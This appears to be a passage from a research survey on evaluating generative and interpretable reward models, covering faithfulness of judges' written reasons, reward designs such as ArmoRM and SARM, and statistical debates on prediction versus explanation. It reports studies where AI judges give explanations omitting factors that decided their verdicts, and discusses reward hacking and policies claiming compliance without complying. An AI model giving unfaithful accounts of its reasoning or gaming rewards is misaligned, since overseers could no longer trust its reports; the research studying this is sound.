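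The measure may also depend on how much of its thinking a model writes down. Lai and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering have lower spurious correctness. This holds for three of the four pairs in their results, but DeepSeek-V3.2 has more spurious correctness in its thinking mode than in its chat mode on every benchmark. On HelpSteer3, the thinking mode was more accurate (77.5% against 75.9%) but had more spurious correctness (29.5% against 24.9%). Perhaps the thinking mode considers the decisive reason in its long private reasoning and then leaves it out of a shorter final judgement. Reporting the length of the judgements would help test this.

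### How training on verdicts affects reasons

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), like Wang's and Lai's teams, found in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that training on verdicts alone, a common practice, can make a model's reasons worse while improving its verdicts. In Lai's experiment, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. In Chen's experiment, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9% while both measures of the reasons fell.

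| Experiment and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang: rationale consistency | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Lai, 14B model: fidelity score | 44.5% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
| Lai, 8B model: fidelity score | 39.5% | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Chen: match with human criteria | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| Chen: right verdicts on matched criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

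The measures differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The decline appears in four of the five rows, all except that of Lai's smaller model, whose fidelity score rose by about a point. All three teams trained Qwen models and measured these results with HelpSteer3 comments, so it is unclear whether other models would behave the same way.

Wang and colleagues found that before training, most of the reasons cited specific evidence, such as where an error occurred. After training on verdicts, more of the reasons were vague. For example, some said that code contained a logical error without locating it. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Their explanation is that checking evidence takes effort and adds little to the reward when simpler cues usually give the same verdict.

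#### Rewarding both

To prevent this, Wang's team multiply two rewards:

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

Average precision measures how many of the human points the model's reasons cover and how high the matching reasons rank in its list. For each matching reason, it takes the fraction of reasons that match, up to and including that one. It then adds these fractions and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the model lists five reasons. If the first and third match, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

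The model receives a reward only if its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so a model can evidently learn to write good reasons without using them to reach its verdicts.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 9.1 points for Qwen3-14B and 6.3 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B. JudgeBench is a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. This suggests that learning the reasons also improved the verdicts, although the combined reward again gave the model more information than a label does.

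On creative writing, which the training data did not focus on, training on verdicts lowered rationale consistency from 23.9% to 16.8%, while the combined reward raised it only to 25.3%, so the combined reward mostly prevented a decline. Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy from the combined reward scored 69.1% and the other scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, the difference was only 2.1 points, and the margins of error overlap.

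#### Checking each criterion separately

A model can also decide on a winner and then claim that this response is better in every respect. Chen and colleagues designed their training method, STEP-GRM, to discourage this. Their reward model writes a list of criteria, says which response each one favours or that it is a tie, and then gives a final verdict. During training, a separate language model judges the responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the other criteria or the final verdict. (They call this model a probe, but it is a full language model, not a small classifier.)

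Part of the reward is the share of criteria on which the reward model and the checker model agree. Suppose the reward model chooses response A and rates it better on all five criteria. If the checker rates A better on two, B better on one and the responses equal on the other two, the reward model gets 2/5 for this part, even if A is the right choice.

A second training signal targets the choice of criteria. It rescores the reward model's own output with a reference rubric provided, and emphasises the parts that the rubric makes more likely. Each signal mainly improved what it was meant to improve. Removing the checker lowered the share of correct verdicts on matched criteria from 65.8% to 56.5%, and removing the rubric lowered the match with human criteria from 35.3% to 28.8%.

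The checker may itself be biased. It learned from evaluations written by a larger Qwen model, and Chen's team kept only those whose final verdict matched the label. If the larger model had adjusted its criterion verdicts to suit its conclusion, the checker could have learned to do the same. The reward also doesn't require the final verdict to follow from the criteria, so a model could judge every criterion correctly and still choose the winner by length.

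Policies trained with the larger STEP-GRM reward model averaged 48.8% on two tests of open-ended responses, compared with 47.1% for an older Skywork scalar reward model. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the version of STEP-GRM that learned from verdicts alone, so it doesn't show whether better reasons caused the gain.

#### Doing without reference reasons

*Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that human explanations are expensive and that matching them doesn't establish that a model's reasons support its verdict. It proposes a method that needs no reference explanations and instead assesses whether the written reasons are valid and consistent with the verdict. When several attempts reach the same right verdict, the method uses differences in the quality of their reasons to create new training pairs.

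Such a method depends on recognising good reasons without a reference, which language models may do badly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three language models to rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. One model reached an AUC of 0.97 when asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The experiment did not involve reward models, but it suggests asking a judge about specific, checkable consequences.

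### Did the written reasons produce the verdict?

Even a perfect match with the reference reasons would not show that the written reasons influenced the verdict. If o3-mini did choose the second set of advertisements because the heading listed them as under 100 characters, its explanation would be faithful, though its judgement was poor. A validator could then predict that a policy would learn to claim compliance without complying. If something else drove the choice, the validator could not use the explanation to predict what a policy might exploit.

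#### Influences that judges leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching invented labels to pairs of responses. In one experiment, the researchers dated one response 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates without changing the responses. They measured how much more often a judge chose a response when it had the newer date, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the dates. Each result comes from 100 pairs, either answers to factual questions or pieces of creative writing.

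| Judge | Type of response | Shift towards the newer date, in points | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Creative | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Creative | 29 | 5% |

A shift of 30 points means that swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's choice on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. None of its explanations mentioned the dates, so for those pairs they left out something that decided the verdict. A date could be relevant to a factual answer, but then the explanation should have mentioned it. Gemma's and Qwen's explanations often mentioned the date for factual answers but almost never for creative writing, although the verdicts shifted about as much for both. Faithful explanations for one kind of response are therefore weak evidence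 of faithful explanations for another. *The Silent Judge* (2025) earlier found a similar preference for newer dates in GPT-4o.

These results may not carry over fully to generative reward models. The judges were older general-purpose models, and the required format put the chosen response before the reason. An explanation written after the verdict cannot influence it. The reward models in Wang's and Chen's experiments write their reasons first.

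Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant labels change a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. They showed judges pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software, with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. A reliable judge's verdicts and explanations should stay the same on average, because the summaries do. They also measured how much the explanation changed when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged. If a judge reaches the same verdict but now gives reasons that suit the false label, its explanation is based on the label instead of the text.

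They found substantial effects of this kind and tried to reduce them by separating the steps of judging. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. It then has to score and rank the summaries from those notes alone, and can't change them. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to labels.

Stability in these tests is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A judge that ignored every label, always chose the longer summary and always praised its accuracy would pass. Tests with labels, like tests with edited responses, detect only the influences that the researchers chose to add.

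#### Stopping the reasoning early

Reasons written before a verdict don't necessarily affect it either, since the model may have picked a winner as soon as it read the responses. There is some evidence from problem-solving that models don't settle on an answer this early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for its answer. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning continued, so the written steps contributed to the answers.

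Judging may differ from solving hard maths problems, which often can't be done at a glance, because a model can easily form a preference between two responses from their length or format. A validator could run the same test on a generative reward model by asking for a verdict before the first reason and after each one. If the early verdicts nearly always match the final one, the reasons probably contribute little. If the verdicts often change and the later ones are more accurate, the reasons are probably helping.

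The validator could also alter the reasons, for example by changing "response A exceeds the limit" to "response A keeps to the limit", and let the model continue to its verdict. If changes like this never affect the verdict, the verdict doesn't depend on the content of the reasons. But *The Last Word Often Wins* also found that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning tends to follow any answer stated in it, even when the steps support a different one. The validator should therefore remove sentences that name the winner before running the test. Otherwise the model could copy the stated conclusion, and its verdict would seem to depend on reasons it hadn't used.

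## Reward models built to be readable, and what that costs in accuracy

A validator who explains a trained reward model by finding features or writing a rubric has to check whether they account for its scores. A developer can avoid that check by building the model so that its score is a combination of named parts. But this restriction might make the model less accurate, and a part may not measure what its name suggests.

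### Named ratings and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, present ArmoRM, which Razin's team later used as their true reward. They froze an ordinary scalar reward model and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from its last activations. Each rating has its own output, called a head. They trained the layer on eight datasets that rate responses on separate scales. Ratings hold more information than preference labels, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

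A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts:

score = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y),

where the weights gᵢ are never negative and add up to one. The gate can give safety a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a maths problem. It doesn't see the response, so two responses to one prompt get the same weights, and a validator can divide the gap between their scores exactly among the heads.

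Most heads gave higher ratings to more verbose responses. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each one:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity,

with λᵢ chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with the verbosity rating on the UltraFeedback dataset. A correlation of zero across a whole dataset can still leave a bias among responses to the same prompt, as Lamparth's team found with another length correction.

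Because the weights change with the prompt, no single direction in the activations represents ArmoRM's score. Nadaf's library uses the unweighted average of the 19 heads for its overall analyses, so its results for ArmoRM are approximate.

### Scores built from sparse features

Other designs get their parts from a sparse autoencoder, which needs no ratings. SARM, the model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, starts with an autoencoder trained on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model, taken at the end of each sentence. The researchers discard the second half of the language model and compute the score directly from the features:

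score = Σ zᵢwᵢ,

where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. They then train the weights and the remaining layers on preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

The score uses only this autoencoder's features, so the autoencoder can't lose anything that matters to the score, as one added after training could. But a feature's meaning can change during training, because the layers below the autoencoder change and the preference loss doesn't require the meaning to stay the same. The researchers therefore label the features after this training by having GPT-4o read texts that activate them.

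In SparseRM, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, the language model stays frozen. The researchers choose 128 autoencoder features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. They measure how far the activations h point along each feature's direction dᵢ, and a small neural network turns the 256 measurements into a score:

score = network(h·d₁, …, h·d₂₅₆).

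SparseRM is less readable than SARM. Each input to its network measures the activations along an identifiable direction, but the network can combine these inputs in any way, so the same direction may raise one response's score and lower another's. An input can also be nonzero when its feature is inactive, because the activations can still point partly along the feature's direction. A description of when the feature is active may therefore not describe what the network receives.

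### Factors that can only add to the score

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a sum in which no term can be negative:

score = Σ θₖΦₖ.

Here θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in a response, and Φₖ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. The model learns a distribution for each, so the score also has a measure of uncertainty. Training rewards the model for predicting the preference labels and penalises it for moving these distributions away from starting assumptions that favour values near zero. As a result, few factors are active for any one response, and many have almost no weight.

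The restriction makes contributions easy to add up, since no factor cancels another, but it makes some preferences harder to read. If the reward model gives lower scores to responses with fabricated references, no factor for fabrication can subtract the points. The lower scores can come only from lower values of other factors, so a validator looking for a penalty wouldn't find one.

### Weights on rubric items

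In the model described in *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model judges each response on many written criteria, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ βⱼsⱼ(x, y),

where sⱼ is the judge's score on item j and βⱼ is its weight. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave, into 329 items. They used 89 in the experiments, mostly those on which the responses varied.

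The judge cannot score some items from the response alone. An answer that agrees with the user may not be sycophantic, so the judge compares it with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the original answer gets a higher sycophancy score.

To set the starting weights, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B to rank responses according to the constitution, and fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gemma's positive weight means that sycophancy raised the reward when the other items were equal. Gemma did not necessarily rank sycophantic responses higher overall.

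#### Changing the sycophancy weight

A developer can change the weights in a readable score and see how the policy changes. Sodhi's team had not tested this for rubrics recovered from a reward model. For each set of weights, the researchers in the later study picked the highest-scoring response to every prompt from a fixed collection and fine-tuned the language model on those picks. They then had the trained model rate a text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it.

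Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models, both for poems and maths solutions, which were in the training data, and for arguments, which were not. Some of the gap remained even under heavy penalties, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score. A model that gave every text three out of five would have no gap, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

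Changing other weights also had predictable effects. Raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones made all three models more conservative, including on political topics excluded from training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and some became more liberal. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored below their starting points.

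Picking from a fixed collection is mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning could push the policy towards behaviour that no item covers, but the researchers say they have not tested this.

### Accuracy against ordinary reward models

The cleanest way to measure how much readability reduces accuracy is to train an ordinary reward model from the same base on the same data and compare the two. Only two of the designs have been compared this way.

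| Design | Test | Ordinary | Readable | Same base and data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RewardBench | 83.6 | 89.0 | Same base, but extra data |
| SARM, larger version | RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 73.6 | Similar base, but different training |
| SparseRM | SafeRLHF | 94.7 | 94.4 | Yes |
| SparseRM | Red-Teaming | 90.3 | 90.2 | Yes |
| SparseRM | TruthfulQA | 93.6 | 93.6 | Yes |
| Non-negative factors, Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 | Yes |
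| Non-negative factors, Gemma 2 2B | RewardBench | 75.7 | 79.7 | Yes |
| Weighted rubric items | None | | | No comparison |

#### Where readability cost little or nothing

The ordinary version of SparseRM is a network of the same kind that reads all the activations instead of 256 measurements. The two differ in accuracy by at most 0.3 points, well within sampling error on roughly 1,000 test pairs. When Liu and colleagues used both versions to filter training pairs for a policy, the policies trained with SparseRM's selection scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher, which may also be noise. The tests cover only safety and truthfulness, so they can't show how the design would affect accuracy on general requests.

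When random directions replaced the chosen ones, SparseRM's accuracy fell by only one to three points, to 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what makes the chosen directions readable.

The non-negative model was more accurate than the ordinary one both on RewardBench and on 8,000 held-out pairs from its own training source. With 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2% with Gemma 2B and from 74.5% to 77.2% with Gemma 2 2B. With 400,000 training pairs, the gains were 4.9 and 2.2 points.

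Whether readability caused the gains is less clear, because the design also adds randomness and a penalty on complexity, both of which can stop a model from overfitting. InfoRM, a method that limits how much information the reward model keeps but doesn't produce a readable score, achieved most of the gain for Gemma 2B with 400,000 pairs. It reached 76.2% on the held-out pairs, compared with 77.0% for the non-negative model and 72.1% for the ordinary one. For Gemma 2 2B, InfoRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with 80.7 against 79.5.

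The gains may also be small for a reward model that is already good. When Duan and colleagues applied their design to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, its RewardBench score rose only from 93.1 to 93.6. They did this by training the finished model further, so even that half point may come from the additional training rather than the design.

Duan and colleagues also report that PPO with the non-negative model raised one policy's average over eight tests by 12.15 points and another's by 6.57. But the published averages for the starting policies don't match their individual test results, and the gains recalculated from those results are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from two tests, one of reading comprehension and one of trivia. Without them, the gain is about 0.6 points.

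#### Where it did cost accuracy

Liu and colleagues also tried giving SparseRM's network the sparse activities of the chosen features, which are more readable because most of them are zero. Accuracy fell to 92.4% on SafeRLHF, 88.4% on Red-Teaming and 91.4% on TruthfulQA, about two points below the ordinary version on each. Switching to measurements along the directions recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy but made the input somewhat less readable.

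In a smaller version of SARM, allowing 48 active features instead of 144 lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 62.5 to 62.0, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Taking features from an earlier layer lowered the score much more, to 36.2 with only the first quarter of the network.

#### Where no fair comparison exists

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall than the reward model it was built on. It gained 11.7 points on hard chat prompts and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. However, its heads and gate learned from many additional datasets, and an ordinary reward model trained on all of that data might have gained as much or more.

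The table compares SARM with Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, which another team trained with its own settings and whose score came from the public leaderboard. Replacing SARM's autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped. To measure how much accuracy SARM loses by being readable, the researchers would have needed to put an ordinary scoring layer on the same half of the language model and train it on the same pairs.

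The leaderboard also makes it hard to judge how much accuracy SARM's design loses. It has listed SARM-4B at 73.8, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 73.1 and a later leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1. The two Skywork models are both ordinary scalar models built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the 11-point gap between them presumably comes from their data and training. Differences that large could easily hide a loss of several points from SARM's design.

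The researchers measured how often the rubric-based model agreed with ordinary reward models, rather than its accuracy. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the versions for Gemma and Qwen agreed with ordinary reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other kinds of prompt. Disagreement could mean that the rubric misses something people care about, or that it leaves out a bias the ordinary models share.

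Leaving something out of a rubric can make a reward model less sensitive to biased labels. In one experiment, researchers relabelled some preferences to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. As the share of biased labels grew, policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped, while those trained with rubric-based models changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the reward model had little means of learning the stereotype. The same limit would stop it from learning a legitimate preference that no item covers.

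### Do the parts measure what their names say?

A score can be the exact sum of its features even if some of those features are mislabelled. One of SARM's features is labelled "ethical considerations" and has a positive weight, but the texts that activate it include an ordinary offer to answer further questions, so it may respond partly to polite endings. An example about reusable code appears under both a feature labelled as calculations and programming and one labelled as general advice.

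In a test of a safety feature, changing its weight raised the scores of correct safety responses and left the distribution for all other responses nearly unchanged. This is good evidence that the feature affects safety scores, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones. The other responses came mostly from different domains, so a rise in the scores of unsafe responses could have been hard to see.

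#### An audit of ArmoRM's heads

Each of ArmoRM's heads was trained on ratings of the attribute it is named after, so the heads should be easier to check than features that someone has to interpret. An independent audit examined them in four ways, using 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset for the first three and adding two other datasets for the fourth.

The audit first tested whether the heads measure different things. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had correlations stronger than 0.7, whether positive or negative. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, and 0.86 between safety and honesty. The 19 heads formed roughly five groups. However, the audit used the ratings from before ArmoRM subtracts verbosity, so some of this overlap may disappear in the scores that ArmoRM combines.

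It then trained probes to predict whether each head's rating was above or below its median. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 92%, but this is little evidence that the heads measure what they are named for. Each head is a linear function of the activations the probes used, so a linear probe should predict its rating well whatever it measures. The probes probably fell short of 100% mainly because the audit had compressed the activations to 50 numbers.

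The third analysis compared the heads' weights, which pointed in nearly independent directions. Their similarity explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the ratings were correlated. The audit concluded that the overlap in ratings comes mostly from the activations. This is possible because two independent directions give correlated ratings if the activations tend to vary along both at once. It is unknown whether retraining could separate the ratings.

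Finally, the audit tested how often each head rated the preferred response higher. A head passed if it did so on at least 65% of pairs with a clear and statistically significant difference. On Anthropic's data, only the readability head passed, at 71%. The safety head reached 52% and the helpfulness head 43%. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 heads passed, with safety at 85%.

The audit then used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses on five scales. The responses in each pair differed by at least two points on one scale and at most one point on the others.

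| Head | Anthropic's data | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity head therefore seems to measure verbosity. It did badly on Anthropic's data because people there often preferred the less verbose response. The result for complexity is similar but rests on only 35 pairs. The evidence for the other three heads is weaker. On 200 pairs selected for helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, while the heads for safety, harmlessness and instruction-following each reached 71%. A validator therefore couldn't be sure that a high helpfulness rating reflected helpfulness rather than one of these other qualities.

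The audit concludes that whether a head looks valid depends on the test data as much as on the model. The comparison supports this, but the audit has several problems:

- It mixes pairs judged on helpfulness with pairs judged on harmlessness. A refusal is often the less harmful response and the less helpful one, so even a good helpfulness head could score below 50%.
- It counts 18 of the 19 heads as passing on HelpSteer2's overall preferences, although four of those in the table are below its own threshold of 65%.
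- It treats HelpSteer2 as independent of ArmoRM, but ArmoRM learned five of its heads from HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset with the same five scales.
- Some of its names for heads, such as "engagement" and "relevance", don't appear in ArmoRM's published list, so its results for individual heads need checking.

It would also help to know how accurate ArmoRM's final score was on the same 800 pairs. If its accuracy was also close to chance, noisy labels would be a better explanation than bad heads.

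### When equal weights don't give equal influence

A readable formula can still mislead someone who takes its weights as a measure of importance. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, examine this problem for rubrics. Their judge is a language model that answers whether a response meets a criterion, and its score is the log of the probability of "yes" minus the log of the probability of "no". They define a criterion's gain as

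Δₖ = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is not.

The judge's confidence may vary across criteria, so the gains Δₖ differ. A criterion with weight wₖ has a real influence of wₖΔₖ on the score.

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria with gains of 12, 3 and 3. Response A meets the second and third and gains (3 + 3)/3 = 2 points, while response B meets only the first and gains 12/3 = 4. B meets fewer criteria but scores higher because the judge is more confident about the first one, even if nobody considers it more important.

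Fan and colleagues divide the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

difference = what equal gains would give + effect of unequal gains + noise in the judge's scores.

In the example, the average gain is 6, so equal gains would put A ahead by 2 points. The unequal gains contribute −4, which reverses the order. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

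The rankings got worse when the researchers tried to fix this by rescaling each criterion so that all gains were equal, even though they used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of prompts with every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain means dividing by a small number, which magnifies the noise in the judge's score along with the useful part.

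A count of the criteria that the judge considers met would be the easiest score to read, but it was less accurate than the average of the judge's scores. With Mistral-7B on the first dataset, the count ranked 74.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 93.5% for the average. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 96.9%. The count gives many responses the same score, and the test treats a tie as a failure when one response should win.

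Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead. For each prompt, their method splits the judge's scores into a low group and a high group, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one, so that a single very confident judgement can no longer outweigh several moderate ones. The share of prompts with every response in the right order rose from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first dataset and from 14.9% to 16.1% on the second. Using the stronger judge without this method helped more, raising the shares to 84.9% and 37.0%.

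The researchers also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Its WritingBench score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the original scores and 52.2 with the limited ones, averaged over three runs each.

In these ranking tests, the better response is the one that meets more criteria, with every criterion counted equally. The method would therefore help less, or even hurt, where one criterion deserves more influence than others. Equal counting also weakens the finding that using the dataset's own importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, since rankings that use those weights should sometimes differ from a simple count.

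The same caution applies to the other readable designs. If ArmoRM's gate gives two heads equal weights but one head's ratings vary twice as much, that head can move the final score twice as far. To see what decided a comparison, a validator should multiply each part's weight by the difference between its scores for the two responses, rather than read the weights alone.

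## Choosing when accuracy and coherence disagree

A developer who compares several reward models on accuracy and on the reasons behind their scores may find that the most accurate one has the worst reasons. Statisticians have argued for decades about a similar choice, between models that predict well and models that explain.

### The argument in statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger one assumes a formula for how the data arose, fits it, and draws conclusions from the fitted weights. The smaller one treats the process that produced the data as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting smog in Los Angeles, sided with the smaller culture and judged a model by its accuracy on data kept out of training.

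One of Breiman's reasons was that many models can fit the same data equally well but imply different explanations of it. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have nearly the same error but differ in which variables appear important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

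He also argued that a readable model can mislead if it predicts badly. In a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 had died, so always predicting survival would be wrong 20.6% of the time. A logistic regression, which doctors can read, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Its weights made two variables look most important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than always predicting survival. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong only 12.3% of the time. Scrambling each variable separately showed that the forest depended mostly on two others, and either of them alone gave an error of 14.3%. Similarly, if a reward model is inaccurate, even a faithful explanation of its scores may reveal very little about what people prefer.

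In a comment printed with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those that produced the data, such as how much cancer rates would fall if doctors used X-rays 10% less. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He accepted that a black box might be the better choice where conditions stay much the same, as in short-term economic forecasting. Choosing the best of four responses from a familiar policy is close to the forecasting case. Long reinforcement learning is closer to the X-ray case, because it changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

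Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats predictive and explanatory power as two separate dimensions and advises researchers to report both. She starts from a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Bias is how far off the model would be on average if someone trained it many times on fresh data, and variance is how much its predictions would change from one training to the next. Someone who wants an explanation tries to minimise bias, while someone who wants predictions cares only about the total error. For example, a correct formula might have no bias but a variance of 4, because it has many weights to estimate from little data. A cruder formula with a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 would add 2 to the noise instead of 4, so it would predict better despite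 being wrong. Similarly, a reward model trained on few labels might predict held-out choices better by relying on length than by judging usefulness, which is harder to learn.

Adding a real reason for a preference to a model also doesn't always make it more accurate. Shmueli's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. One of the winning teams found that facts about a film, such as its actors and director, explained some of the viewers' behaviour but didn't improve a well-tuned model based on past ratings.

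### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how far equally accurate models can differ. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and accuracy on one kind of damage hardly predicted accuracy on another.

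Something similar happens in language models. In one study, 100 models trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out accuracy. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model has to use a bad cue. For example, doctors had used surgical ink to mark skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. The ink held information that the rest of the image might lack, so ignoring it would have made the classifier less accurate on similar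 photographs. But the ink would not help a classifier meant to examine lesions before any doctor had.

Whether making a reward model rely on better reasons lowers its accuracy depends on what is wrong with the labels. If annotators choose longer responses even when the extra length is worthless, a reward model that ignores length will match fewer of their labels. If the labels merely fail to separate length from quality, some equally accurate reward model may rely on quality, and the developer can look for it without giving up accuracy.

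D'Amour's team didn't test reward models, but a developer could repeat their experiment by training a reward model several times with different random seeds. If accuracy stays the same while sensitivity to padding varies, the problem is underspecification, and the developer can keep the version that padding affects least. For the team's image classifiers, keeping the best of ten would raise accuracy on pixelated images by about 3.7 points on average, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, if the results on those images follow a bell curve. If every version of the reward model rewards padding equally, the cause is more likely the labels or the language model that all the versions started from. A version chosen for its low sensitivity to padding would still need a separate test for sycophancy.

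### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, proposed a way to decide which of several competing hypotheses to accept, and applied it to cases such as Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists the principles in a revised form:

- Coherence is mutual. If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
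- A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and with any other hypotheses that the explanation needs. The more of these there are, the weaker the coherence.
- Analogous explanations of analogous facts support each other.
- Observations have some credibility of their own.
- Contradictory statements do not cohere.
- Hypotheses that explain the same fact compete, unless they are part of one explanation.
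- Whether to accept a statement depends on how it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations loses credibility if many of the rest remain unexplained.

Thagard's program ECHO turns these principles into a network in which each statement has a value between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Links between coherent statements pull their values up together, links between competing statements push their values apart, and the program updates all the values until they stop changing.

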